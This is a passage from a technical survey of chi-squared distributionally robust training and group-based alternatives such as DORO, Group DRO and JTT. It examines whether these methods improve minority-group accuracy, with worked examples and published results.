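where B is the largest possible loss. For a large radius, the amount of data needed to keep this bound fixed grows roughly in proportion to r. Moving from the tight radius of 9 for a 10% group to the 162 implied by the published constant takes about 15 times as many examples. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* reports a matching pattern in experiments, where the average gap between performance on the sample and on new data grew with the radius.

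The sample size also sets a ceiling. Putting all the weight on one of n examples gives it a weight of n, and the divergence is

[(n − 1)² + (n − 1)]/n = n − 1.

No reweighting of n examples has a chi-squared divergence above n − 1, so at any radius r of n − 1 or more, robust training minimises the single highest loss in the sample. With 500 examples the limit is 499, so the table's radius of 722 exceeds it.

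With minibatches, a much smaller radius is enough to put all the weight on one example. If training computes the weights separately in batches of 128, any radius of 127 or more puts all the weight on the highest-loss example in each batch. The published constant for a 10% group is large enough to do this. At the tight radius of 9, the ball still contains an even weighting of the 13 highest-loss examples in the batch.

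### Radii that shrink with the sample

The radii in work on sampling noise shrink as the sample size n grows, usually in proportion to 1/n, so they are tiny by comparison. They are meant to give a reliable upper bound on the average risk.

The mean-plus-deviation formula makes the connection clear. With r = z²/n, the robust risk is

m + zσ/√n,

which is the usual upper confidence limit for a mean. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and r is about 2.7/n. With 10,000 examples, the radius is 0.00027. If everyone within a group has the same loss, a ball of this size can raise a 5% minority's weight only to 5.4%.

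Even for this purpose, a smaller ball can give a valid bound on the average despite having little or no chance of containing the true distribution, as *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes. Under the standard large-sample approximation, containing a whole distribution over 100 categories takes a radius about 45 times as large as bounding one average does.

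*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves a similar result for balls defined by how far probability has to move between outcomes. The smallest radius at which the robust objective is a valid upper bound with a given probability is never larger than the smallest radius at which the ball contains the true distribution with that probability. The first radius depends on the loss and the set of possible decisions, so it has to be found again for each problem.

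*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) searches for such a radius directly in its simulations. It solves the problem at each candidate radius and records the share of a fixed set of batches in which the robust objective is a valid upper bound. If no candidate reaches the target share, it keeps doubling the largest radius until one does.

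The same search could choose a radius for a hidden minority only if the test batches contained a larger share of that minority than the training data. Batches with the usual 5% would test the bound on the average risk, and that bound can hold even when the minority's own risk is far higher.

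## Does robust training lower minority error on real data?

Chi-squared robust training (DRO) has lowered minority error on some real datasets and raised it on others. It clearly lowered the error in digit recognition, where labels are reliable and one classifier can serve both groups. On tables of personal data, its results range from modestly better to much worse than those of ordinary training (ERM). One likely reason is that DRO gives more weight to any example with a high loss, including mislabeled ones.

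### Handwritten and typewritten digits

In a 2018 experiment, Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers to recognise handwritten digits. Typewritten digits were the minority, making up between 0 and 10% of the training data. The table gives the error on typewritten digits under ERM and under robust training with r = 100 (ρ = 50 in the paper).

| Typewritten share of training data | ERM | Chi-squared DRO |
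|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.61% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |

Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. When the minority group has a 10% share, its gain in accuracy roughly cancels this loss in the overall error rate.

Robust training removed about 70% of the typewritten errors when typewritten examples made up 10% of the sample, but only 14% when they made up 1%. The difference is probably due to the small number of typewritten examples. Reweighting can make them count for more, but it cannot add typefaces that are missing from the sample. A limit on the weights does not explain the difference, because a radius of 100 lets even a 1% group receive all the weight.

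Robust training raised majority error only slightly because the groups hardly conflict. A 7 has the same label in either style, so a flexible enough classifier can do well on both. In the two-group Gaussian example, by contrast, people with the same features need different labels, and robust training added about 20 majority errors for each minority error it avoided.

Duchi and Namkoong also trained a classifier to tell 120 dog breeds apart, which tests performance on many small groups at once. Across their experiments, they report that robust training lowered losses on difficult subpopulations but moderately reduced average performance.

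### Tables of personal data

More recent results on tabular data are less favourable. In 2026, Kim and colleagues compared many methods on five datasets covering census incomes, bank marketing calls, credit card defaults, online shopping and taxi rides. They also included six income-prediction settings from US census data (ACS Income). Three of these use the same state for training and testing, and the other three use different states.

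Every task has two labels, so pairing the label with a two-valued attribute, such as sex, gives four groups. Kim and colleagues record the accuracy of the worst group and the mean accuracy of the four groups, then average each over several attributes. In most cases, the worst group probably consists of people with the rarer label. On the credit card data, for example, ERM classified only 28.5% of the worst group correctly.

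The first comparison uses an ordinary neural network. Kim and colleagues trained the ERM version themselves and took the chi-squared results from Tong and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark they used.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DRO | Group mean, ERM | Group mean, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult) | 45.3% | 50.1% | 73.5% | 71.9% |
| Bank marketing | 42.0% | 40.0% | 71.9% | 70.9% |
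| Credit card default | 28.5% | 34.2% | 63.7% | 62.0% |
| Online shopping | 50.1% | 52.4% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Taxi rides | 57.4% | 62.4% | 75.3% | 68.3% |
| ACS Income, same state | 63.7% | 65.0% | 77.9% | 75.9% |
| ACS Income, different state | 62.6% | 60.9% | 77.2% | 73.4% |

On the five datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 47.8% under DRO and 44.7% under ERM. This three-point gain is not much larger than the typical variation of 2.4 points between DRO runs. The DRO and ERM results also come from different papers, so differences in tuning could account for some of the gap. Over the six census settings, worst-group accuracy was about 63% under both methods.

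The second comparison is better controlled, because only the objective changes. Kim and colleagues trained a small network that adjusts how TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, spreads its attention over the labelled rows. This network has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the total, and the rest of the model stayed fixed. They trained it once on the mean loss and four times on the chi-squared objective, each time with a different radius.

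The paper sets ρ = (1/α − 1)², where α is the group share the user enters. This gives r = 2(1/α − 1)², the same doubled radius that the published constant produces.

| α entered | Radius r | 1/(1 + r) | Worst group, five datasets | Worst group, ACS Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean loss) | 0 | 100% | 47.34% | 65.26% |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 53% | 47.19% | 63.27% |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 18% | 37.75% | 59.40% |
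| 0.2 | 32 | 3.0% | 37.21% | 59.55% |
| 0.1 | 162 | 0.6% | 37.14% | 60.08% |

Training on the mean loss gave the highest worst-group accuracy in both columns. The smallest robust radius made almost no difference on the five datasets and lowered worst-group accuracy by two points on ACS Income. The larger radii lowered it by about ten points on the five datasets and by five to six points on ACS Income. Mean group accuracy on the five datasets also fell, from 73.3% to between 69.4% and 69.7% at the three largest radii, so the worst group's drop in accuracy brought no gain for the other groups.

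Kim and colleagues conclude that emphasising high-loss examples may not be enough to help the worst group. The small number of trainable parameters does not explain the result, because worst-group accuracy on the five datasets rose to 72.6% when they trained the same 8,320 parameters on the worst of several groups estimated from the data.

### Could the radius explain the losses?

Oversized radii could explain part of the result. Entering α = 0.1 gave a radius of 162 instead of the tight radius of 9, and α = 0.4 gave 4.5 instead of 1.5. However, nearly all of the damage had already occurred at 4.5, which is a reasonable radius for protecting a group that makes up 18% of the data. The experiment included no radius below 0.89 or between 0.89 and 4.5, so we don't know whether a small radius would have helped.

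The third column of the table suggests why accuracy fell so sharply. Once a classifier's error rate reaches 1/(1 + r), all the weight can fall on its mistakes, so its robust risk is at least 0.69, the logistic loss at the decision boundary. A model that gives everyone a probability of one half has a robust risk of exactly 0.69 at any radius. The robust objective is therefore no better for a classifier with 18% error at r = 4.5, or 3% error at r = 32, than for this constant model. Kim and colleagues report group accuracies instead of overall error rates, so it is hard to tell on which datasets the classifier reached this threshold at r = 4.5, but it almost certainly did on all of them at r = 32.

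In the Gaussian example, this pressure led robust training to flatten the scores. In TabPFN, flatter scores could particularly harm people with the rarer label. The model's predicted probability for a label is the share of its attention on rows with that label. If attention spreads evenly over the table, that probability becomes the label's overall frequency, and the model predicts the common label for everyone. The robust objective rewards spreading the attention because this lowers the largest losses, but it also lowers accuracy on people with the rarer label. This mechanism fits the results, but the paper does not report how the predicted probabilities changed.

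### Outliers as an explanation

The most common explanation for poor results is that robust training is sensitive to outliers. This sensitivity fits the earlier result that robust training behaves like ERM with a steeper loss.

Zhai and colleagues tested this explanation in *DORO* (2021) using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 people and measured its accuracy on four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Robust training was less accurate than ERM on average and on the worst group, and its accuracy fluctuated from one epoch to the next.

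They then trained a model by ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses and started again with a fresh model. After five rounds, 4,049 examples remained, and robust training on them was accurate and stable. Finally, they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. ERM became slightly worse, and robust training became much worse and unstable again.

The last step shows that wrong labels can do this damage, but it is less clear that the 1,000 removed examples were errors. They made up a fifth of the training data, and the authors acknowledge that their procedure may remove normal examples and miss some outliers. ERM's test error on COMPAS is about 31%, probably because reoffending is hard to predict, so many of the removed examples may be correct records of unexpected outcomes.

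The error-rate limit provides a second possible explanation for the results of the same experiment. At 31% error, a radius of about 2.3 is enough to make the classifier's robust loss equal to that of a constant prediction of one half. If the model had misclassified all 1,000 of the removed people, removing them would have cut its training error to about 14% and raised that radius to about 6. This explanation would also account for the robust loss falling steadily while accuracy jumped around, because a small change in the model can reverse many predictions when every predicted probability is close to one half.

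### How much weight wrong labels attract

We can calculate the effect of wrong labels in the two-group Gaussian example. Suppose group B is 5% of the data and a random 2% of group A's labels are wrong. With the boundary at group A's threshold, t = 2, wrong labels make up 1.9% of the data and misclassified members of B make up 2.1%. Their average distances from the boundary are also similar, at 0.36 and 0.34.

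A misclassified member of B has features that sum to between 1.4 and 2, so it is never more than 0.6 from the boundary, but about 18% of the mislabelled members of A are farther away than that. The next table shows where the worst-case weight goes if the scores are steep, so that a mistake's loss is proportional to its distance from the boundary.

| Radius | B's share of the weight, all labels correct | B's share, 2% of A's labels wrong | Share of the wrong labels |
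|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| 19 | 59% | 39% | 37% |
| 100 | 100% | 38% | 62% |
| 515 or more | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The tight radius for a 5% group is 19. At that radius, the mislabeled examples get almost as much weight as all of group B. The published constant implies a radius of 722 for a group this size, which would put all the weight on the mislabeled examples.

Whether high weights on wrong labels move the boundary depends on the direction of the errors. A member of A with a sum of 3 and a wrong negative label pulls the boundary up, while one with a sum of 1 and a wrong positive label pulls it down. These pulls nearly cancel if the errors are random, but add up if the errors all go in one direction. The table gives the best boundaries for steep scores, with r = 19 for robust training.

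| Labels in group A | ERM boundary | DRO boundary | DRO's accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.98 | 1.89 | 64% |
| 2% wrong, at random | 1.98 | 1.91 | 63% |
| 2% wrong, all positives recorded as negative | 2.00 | almost 2.00 | 59% |
| 2% wrong, all negatives recorded as positive | 1.95 | 1.85 | 66% |

Wrongly marking members of A as negative cancels the whole benefit of robust training for B. Errors in the other direction help B, but only because B happens to lie on that side of the boundary.

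When training also chooses the slope, random errors mainly make the scores flatter, lowering ERM's slope from about 14 to about 10 in this example. Flatter scores can make a model look more robust than it is. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong gave 10% of the examples the wrong label, trained linear classifiers on 100 points and then rotated the true boundary for the test data. Robust training had a higher average loss than ERM without rotation, but a much lower one after a large rotation. A rotation of 180 degrees reverses the true labels, so the lower loss there probably came from less extreme scores rather than from more correct predictions.

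### DORO: discard the highest losses first

DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, is the remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose. It assumes that a fraction ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution and the rest from the clean distribution P:

P_train = (1 − ε)P + ε P_outlier.

The DORO risk is the lowest robust risk obtainable by removing a fraction ε of the training distribution. For a given model, removing the examples with the highest losses achieves this minimum. Training therefore discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and takes the usual robust training step on the rest.

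The discarded examples can change at every step, so no example leaves the training set permanently. The user chooses ε, which should be at least as large as the true share of outliers.

The theory in the paper suggests that chi-squared training suffers more from outliers than conditional value at risk (CVaR) does. If the loss has bounded high moments, a fraction ε of outliers unavoidably increases the robust risk by an amount that scales nearly as √ε for the chi-squared ball and nearly as ε for CVaR. The chi-squared ball is more sensitive because it lets outliers get more weight. For example, the chi-squared ball at r = 9 and CVaR at level 10% both cover every 10% group, but outliers that make up 1% of the data can receive 31% of the weight in the chi-squared ball and at most 10% under CVaR.

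The paper also bounds the worst-group risk on clean data. The bound is the larger of three times the DORO risk and

(3σ/α)·√(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ² is an upper limit on the mean squared loss. With α = 10% and ε = 1%, this second term is 3.0σ. Without any robust training, the average loss of a 10% group cannot exceed σ/√α, or 3.2σ, so the guarantee adds little in this case.

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, where they defined 4 groups, and on CelebA (with blond hair as the label) and the CivilComments toxicity benchmark, where they defined 16 groups each. The table shows test accuracy as a percentage, with 95% confidence intervals for the worst group.

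| Dataset | Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 ± 0.2 |
| | Chi-squared DRO | 67.9 | 67.3 ± 0.6 |
| | Chi-squared DORO | 69.6 | 69.2 ± 0.1 |
| CelebA | ERM | 95.0 | 53.9 ± 2.0 |
| | Chi-squared DRO | 83.9 | 67.8 ± 3.2 |
| | Chi-squared DORO | 82.2 | 68.3 ± 1.8 |
| CivilComments | ERM | 92.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| | Chi-squared DRO | 90.1 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| | Chi-squared DORO | 90.1 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

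Plain chi-squared DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points on CelebA but lowered average accuracy by 11 points. It made no clear difference on CivilComments and did worse than ERM on COMPAS.

DORO had higher worst-group accuracy than DRO on all three datasets, but the intervals overlap on two of them. The CVaR version of DORO did better on CelebA, with 72.2% worst-group accuracy and 92.9% average accuracy. Its average accuracy was only 2 points lower than ERM's. This fits the theory that CVaR is less exposed to outliers, although the paper tuned each method separately.

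The comparison relies on group labels. Zhai and colleagues saved the model after every epoch, or more often on CivilComments, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also chose α and ε by worst-group accuracy. They tried selecting models without group labels, for example by the lowest CVaR or CVaR-DORO risk, but none of the strategies they tried worked well.

That selection matters more for an unstable method. In a CelebA experiment with α = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, they measured the standard deviation of test accuracy across epochs.

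| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Chi-squared DRO | 8.9 points | 19.1 points |
| Chi-squared DORO | 1.6 points | 13.0 points |

Discarding 1% of each batch made average accuracy much steadier, but worst-group accuracy still varied a lot. Stopping training at an arbitrary epoch could therefore produce a much worse model than the one reported.

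The CelebA results also support using a moderate radius. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, but both versions of DORO did best on the worst group at α = 0.25. For chi-squared DORO, that α gives a radius of 9, while the tight radius for a group of 0.8% is about 124.

### Survival models with added outliers

A 2026 study of survival models, which predict the time until an event, reports a more mixed effect of outliers. A common measure of accuracy for these models is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of people that the model puts in the right order. Random guessing gives a C-index of 0.5.

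Hu and Chen (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*, applied the chi-squared ball to the Cox model, a standard survival model. A patient's loss in this model depends on the predicted risks of everyone still under observation when that patient's event occurs, but the usual theory assumes that each example's loss depends only on that example. They therefore split the training set and compared each patient in one part only with patients in the other. On three standard datasets, their approach often scored better on fairness measures than existing methods, including some that used sensitive attributes in training, though with some loss of accuracy.

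In *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) tested how outliers in the training data affect robust survival models. In their simulation, 90% of the data came from one group, 8% from another and 2% from an outlier distribution in which the features had the opposite effect from the majority group. The ordinary Cox model was fairly stable, with a worst-group C-index of about 0.55, while the model trained with the chi-squared method fluctuated widely.

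Their own method first reduces the weight of suspected outliers and then raises the weight of the worst remaining examples, much like the CVaR version of DORO. It also fluctuated when they turned off the first step. When they let it discount 5% of the data and changed nothing else, it became stable and reached a worst-group C-index of about 0.70. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the instability.

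They also used two medical datasets, METABRIC (breast cancer) and FLC (survival in the general population). They created outliers by replacing the survival times of the highest-risk 2% of training patients for linear models and 5% for neural networks. They chose the robust methods' settings without group labels, using the average of the highest validation losses. The table shows the worst-group C-index when that average covers the top 10% of losses.

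| Dataset and model | Ordinary Cox | Chi-squared, split sample | Chi-squared, full sample | With outlier discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC, linear | 0.501 | 0.574 | 0.459 | 0.613 |
| METABRIC, neural network | 0.508 | 0.533 | 0.395 | 0.585 |
| FLC, linear | 0.618 | 0.626 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| FLC, neural network | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.561 | 0.630 |

Split-sample chi-squared training beat the ordinary Cox model in all four cases, despite the outliers. Using the top 5% of losses to choose the settings gave the same result in three of the four cases. The gains were clear only for the linear METABRIC model. On FLC, the gains were 0.008 or less, while the standard deviations across ten runs were about 0.03. The full-sample version did worse than ordinary Cox training in every case.

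On METABRIC, split-sample robust training also improved the overall ranking of patients, raising the linear model's C-index from 0.618 to 0.667. But its predicted survival probabilities were less accurate, with an average squared error of 0.183 compared with 0.176 for ordinary training. Someone who needs the probabilities themselves, for example to advise patients, might prefer the ordinary model.

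### When a rare group looks like a set of errors

Zhai and colleagues present DORO as an answer to Hashimoto and colleagues, who asked whether a method can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. A method can do both if outliers have higher losses than members of the minority. Otherwise, it cannot tell outliers from minority members by loss alone, and in some cases it cannot do so even with the features and labels.

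The Gaussian example shows the first difficulty. Suppose again that 2% of A's labels are wrong at random and that the boundary is at 2. Mislabeled examples then make up 1.9% of the data. If DORO discards the 1.9% of the data with the highest losses, only 44% of the discarded examples are mislabeled. The other 56% are members of B, and they include more than half of B's misclassified members. Discarding only the top 0.3% would remove only mislabeled examples, but it would leave more than 80% of the mislabeled examples in the data.

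The risk of discarding minority examples is realistic for small groups. In the CelebA stability experiment, DORO discarded 1% of each batch, and the smallest group made up only 0.8% of the data, so in principle DORO could have discarded that whole group at every step. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose and then fell as ε increased, which one would expect if a larger ε discarded more of the minority.

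The second difficulty remains even with unlimited data. Consider two populations with the same distribution of features:

- In the first, 5% of people belong to group B, and all the labels are correct. Among people whose features sum to 1.7, 5% are positive because they belong to B.
- In the second, there is only one group, and everyone with a sum below 2 is truly negative. Among people with a sum of 1.7, 5% have a wrong positive label, and the error rate at every other sum between 1.4 and 2 equals B's share there in the first population.

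These populations produce identical training data, but lowering the boundary from 2 towards 1.7 would reduce the minority's error in the first and only create mistakes in the second. No method that uses only the features and labels can distinguish them, whatever its radius or discard fraction.

Outside information can distinguish mislabeled examples from correctly labeled examples of a real group. For instance, someone can check the labels on a sample of the highest-loss examples before training discards them or gives them more weight. If most of the labels are right, discarding the examples is likely to harm a real group. If most are wrong, correcting the labels is better than discarding the examples or giving them more weight.

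## Does knowing the groups give a better boundary?

Knowing the groups gives the minority a better boundary if the recorded groups are the ones that need different boundaries. Group labels let training weight whole groups, so the weight meant for a minority can no longer go to a few hard examples instead. In the two-group Gaussian example with group B at 5%, weighting whole groups moves the linear boundary to 1.70, compared with 1.97 under exact example-level training. B's accuracy rises from about 60% to 75%, but A's falls from about 98% to 75%.

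### One weight per group

Hu and colleagues keep the chi-squared ball but require all members of a group to have the same relative weight, v_k for group k. The ball then contains the group weights that satisfy

α_1(v_1 − 1)² + … + α_K(v_K − 1)² ≤ r,

where the v_k average 1 when weighted by the group shares. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for individual losses now applies to the group risks and gives

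R_group = R + √r · σ_G, where σ_G² = α_1(R_1 − R)² + … + α_K(R_K − R)².

This holds as long as no group weight is negative. The variance of the individual losses is σ_G² plus the average variance within groups, and group-level training drops the second term. R_group never exceeds the example-level robust risk, because every group reweighting is also an example reweighting with the same divergence. R_group is still an upper bound on the risk of any recorded group with a share of at least 1/(1 + r).

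The difference is large in the earlier example, where every member of a 10% minority has a loss of 1, while the majority has an average loss of 0.32 with a long tail of high losses.

| Radius | Minority's weight, example-level | Minority's weight, group-level | Robust risk, example-level | Robust risk, group-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 40% | 1.26 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 31% | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
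| 19 or more | 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 |

From a radius of 9 upwards, the group-level risk equals the minority's actual risk.

### Why the equivalence theorems fail

Hu and colleagues' first theorem, on the 0-1 loss, assumes that the worst-case weights can apply to mistakes alone. Group weights apply to a group's correct predictions too, so a classifier that makes more mistakes can have a lower robust risk. This happens in the Gaussian example when B is 5% of the data.

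| Boundary t | Overall error | Group-level 0-1 risk, r = 1 | r = 4 | r = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.1% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1.9 | 10.2% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 1.8 | 18.0% | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 1.7 | 24.9% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At r = 19, the order reverses, and the boundary with the most mistakes has the lowest risk. The best boundary jumps from 2.0 to 1.7 at a radius of about 6.5.

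With the logistic loss, the boundary moves gradually as the radius grows. At r = 1, B can have 27% of the weight, which puts the boundary between 1.89 and 1.76, the ERM boundaries for shares of 20% and 40%. The boundary reaches 1.7 at a radius of 4.26, where B can have half the weight. The two groups then have equal risks, so reweighting them cannot raise the average loss, and increasing the radius has no further effect. The slope stays above zero, whereas a large example-level radius reduced it to zero.

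By the second theorem, a fully flexible model finds the Bayes boundary of the training distribution. The proof relies on moving weight between people with the same features but different labels, which group weights alone cannot do. With equal group weights, a flexible model in the Gaussian example predicts "positive" for sums between 1.4 and 1.7, where B is now more common than A, and "negative" between 1.7 and 2. Each group's error is about 16%, lower than the linear boundary's 25%, but the rule is strange because raising someone's sum from 1.6 to 1.8 changes the prediction from positive to negative.

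The third theorem replaces the worst-case weights with a steeper loss, which is valid only if examples with equal losses have equal weights. Under group weighting, two examples with equal losses can have different weights if they belong to different groups.

### Hu and colleagues' experiments

In experiments published in 2018, Hu and colleagues compared ERM, example-level DRO and group-level DRO using linear classifiers. To create hidden sub-categories, they merged classes within each of four datasets. For example, they trained a classifier to separate odd from even digits and treated each of the ten digits as a group. They set r = 0.5, chose the L2 penalty by cross-validation and averaged over 50 random splits.

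They measured the ordinary error rate and a "structural adversarial risk", which is the highest test error that any group reweighting within the ball can produce. The table gives both as percentages.

| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | Example-level DRO | Group-level DRO | Structural risk: ERM | Example-level DRO | Group-level DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 19.0 | 19.6 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 29.7 | 27.3 |
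| Satimage (satellite images) | 36.4 | 41.1 | 39.6 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 47.0 |
| Letter (printed letters) | 17.4 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 38.0 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| MNIST (digits) | 13.3 | 13.5 | 15.6 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 18.6 |

Example-level DRO did worse than ERM on both measures on all four datasets, although the differences on MNIST were no larger than the variation between splits. Group-level DRO had the lowest structural risk on three datasets but not on Letter, where it also raised ordinary error by almost 6 points.

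The logistic losses suggest why example-level training did badly. On Satimage its average loss was 0.69, the same as always predicting a probability of one half, and it stayed at 0.69 under both kinds of worst-case reweighting. Training had therefore pushed the predicted probabilities almost all the way to one half. Group-level training pushed them nearly as far on this dataset, with an average loss of 0.68, but made fewer mistakes.

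Hu and colleagues also used the classes as the groups on eight datasets. Group-level DRO had the lowest structural risk on all eight, and example-level DRO beat ERM on four, by at most 0.9 points. On a small blood-donation dataset, group-level DRO lowered structural risk from 47.4% to 36.6% but raised ordinary error from 22.2% to 33.0%.

These tests give group-level training an advantage, because the structural risk uses the same groups and radius as the training objective. They show that the method works as intended on new data, whereas example-level training often doesn't, even when judged by its own 0-1 risk.

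### Group DRO

Group DRO drops the radius and minimises the highest group risk:

minimise over θ the largest of R_1(θ), …, R_K(θ).

This is the group-level chi-squared objective with a radius of at least 1/α_min − 1, where α_min is the smallest group's share. A ball of that radius contains every mixture of the groups. In Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, the minimum radius is about 85.

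Sagawa and colleagues train the model and the group weights together. The weights q_1, …, q_K start equal and sum to 1, and each step works as follows:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η_q is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, scaled by q_g.

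With η_q = 0.01, a loss of 3 raises a group's weight by about 3% before rescaling, and a loss of 0.1 raises it by 0.1%. The weights therefore reflect many past examples, and one unusual loss has little effect.

If training samples the groups equally, it uses each of the 56 images in the smallest Waterbirds group about 62 times as often as an image from the largest group, so the model can easily memorise those 56. Even with a strong penalty, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This term is larger for small groups, so training pushes their loss lower to allow for the larger gap.

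Theory for Group DRO mostly assumes convex losses. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for one non-convex case, a single neuron with squared loss and arbitrary label noise. They allow an optional chi-squared or Kullback–Leibler penalty on unequal group weights. The squared distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is at most a constant times the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error. A single neuron is much simpler than a deep network, but the result shows that a guarantee is possible without convex losses or clean labels.

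### Could fixed weights do the same job?

Słowik and Bottou (2022) prove in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* that any local minimum of Group DRO is a stationary point of ordinary training on some fixed mixture of the groups. If no weighted average of the group risks' gradients is zero, some small change to the model lowers every group's risk. This lowers the highest risk, so the model was not at a local minimum.

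The theorem requires only differentiable group risks when the number of groups is finite. For an infinite family of distributions, it also requires smooth, bounded gradients and tightness, meaning that the distributions cannot spread their probability out indefinitely. Reweightings of a finite training set are always tight.

The converse requires an adjusted objective, the maximum over groups of R_k(θ) − c_k, where c_k is a calibration constant for group k. Any local minimum of training on a fixed mixture is also a local minimum of this objective if each c_k equals group k's risk at that point. Choosing mixture weights is therefore much like choosing how much higher one group's risk may be than another's.

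With convex losses, a stationary point is a global minimum, so the right fixed weights make the robust solution an optimum of ordinary training, though not necessarily the only one. In the median example with equal group weights, every estimate between the two groups has an average loss of 1, while Group DRO gives the midpoint.

With non-convex losses, the stationary point can be a maximum, as it is for the 0-1 loss in the Gaussian example. Group DRO chooses the midpoint, 1.7, where the equally weighted average error is 24.9%, compared with 20.5% at either group's own threshold. Słowik and Bottou expect this exception to be rare in large neural networks, but they do not prove it. Large networks can also fit the training data perfectly, in which case neither method's weights have much effect.

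Their own example is a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained with the hinge loss. The training data contains a majority group and a minority group that need different decision boundaries.

| Training | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97% | 58% |
| Group-level DRO | 83% | 82% |

*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes this as a rise in average accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%. That average gives the two groups equal weight. If each person counted equally, average accuracy would rise only if the minority made up more than about 37% of the population.

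In its simplest form, the algorithm adds another copy of the worst group's data to the training set, retrains and repeats. Once the mixture of groups stops changing, one could train on it with ordinary software. Finding the right weights is hard because they depend on the model class, the loss and the calibration constants. Equal weights are right in the Gaussian example only because the groups are mirror images of each other.

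No weights, fixed or adaptive, can reduce a group's risk below what the same model class achieves when trained for that group alone. If poor cameras keep one group's loss at 0.6 or above while another could reach 0.1, plain Group DRO lets the second group's loss rise towards 0.6 in exchange for even tiny gains in the first. Słowik and Bottou recommend finding the best achievable loss for each group separately and using it as that group's calibration constant. They advise fixing the data or the model before using DRO if those losses are unacceptable.

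### Inferring a hard group from mistakes

In 2021, *Just Train Twice* introduced JTT, which uses a first model's mistakes in place of group labels on the training data. JTT trains a model by ERM for a limited number of epochs, records the training examples that model misclassifies, and trains a second model with extra copies of those examples. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, with every method tuned on group-labelled validation data.

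| Dataset | ERM | Conditional value at risk | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

JTT and conditional value at risk both put extra weight on examples with high losses. JTT selects these examples once, while conditional value at risk selects them again at every step. On Waterbirds, JTT's list contained nearly 90% of the worst group throughout training. The share that conditional value at risk selected fluctuated and sometimes fell to 20%. Updating JTT's list every 10 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when it was updated every 50.

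The Gaussian example suggests a reason. With the boundary at 2, all the misclassified examples are members of B. JTT would keep the extra weight on them as the boundary moves down, but methods that update the weights would start shifting weight to the members of A that the new boundary misclassifies.

In another test, replacing every example on the Waterbirds list with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. JTT's benefit there came almost entirely from giving more weight to the right groups, rather than to particular examples within them.

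More recent methods now perform about as well as Group DRO. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments and adds results for its own method. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | Use of group labels | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 59.1% |
| JTT | Validation data, for tuning | 79.0% |
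| XRM with Group DRO | None | 83.1% |
| Group DRO | Training data, and validation data for tuning | 83.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation data, for fitting and tuning | 83.8% |
| ProME | Validation data, for fitting and tuning | 87.0% |

XRM infers the groups without group labels and then runs Group DRO on them. Deep feature reweighting keeps a trained network's features and refits its last layer on validation data, with equal weight for each group. ProME first infers two groups by how much closer each example is to the average features of its own class than to those of the other class, and trains a network on these groups. It then refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network, as deep feature reweighting does, and keeps the best version.

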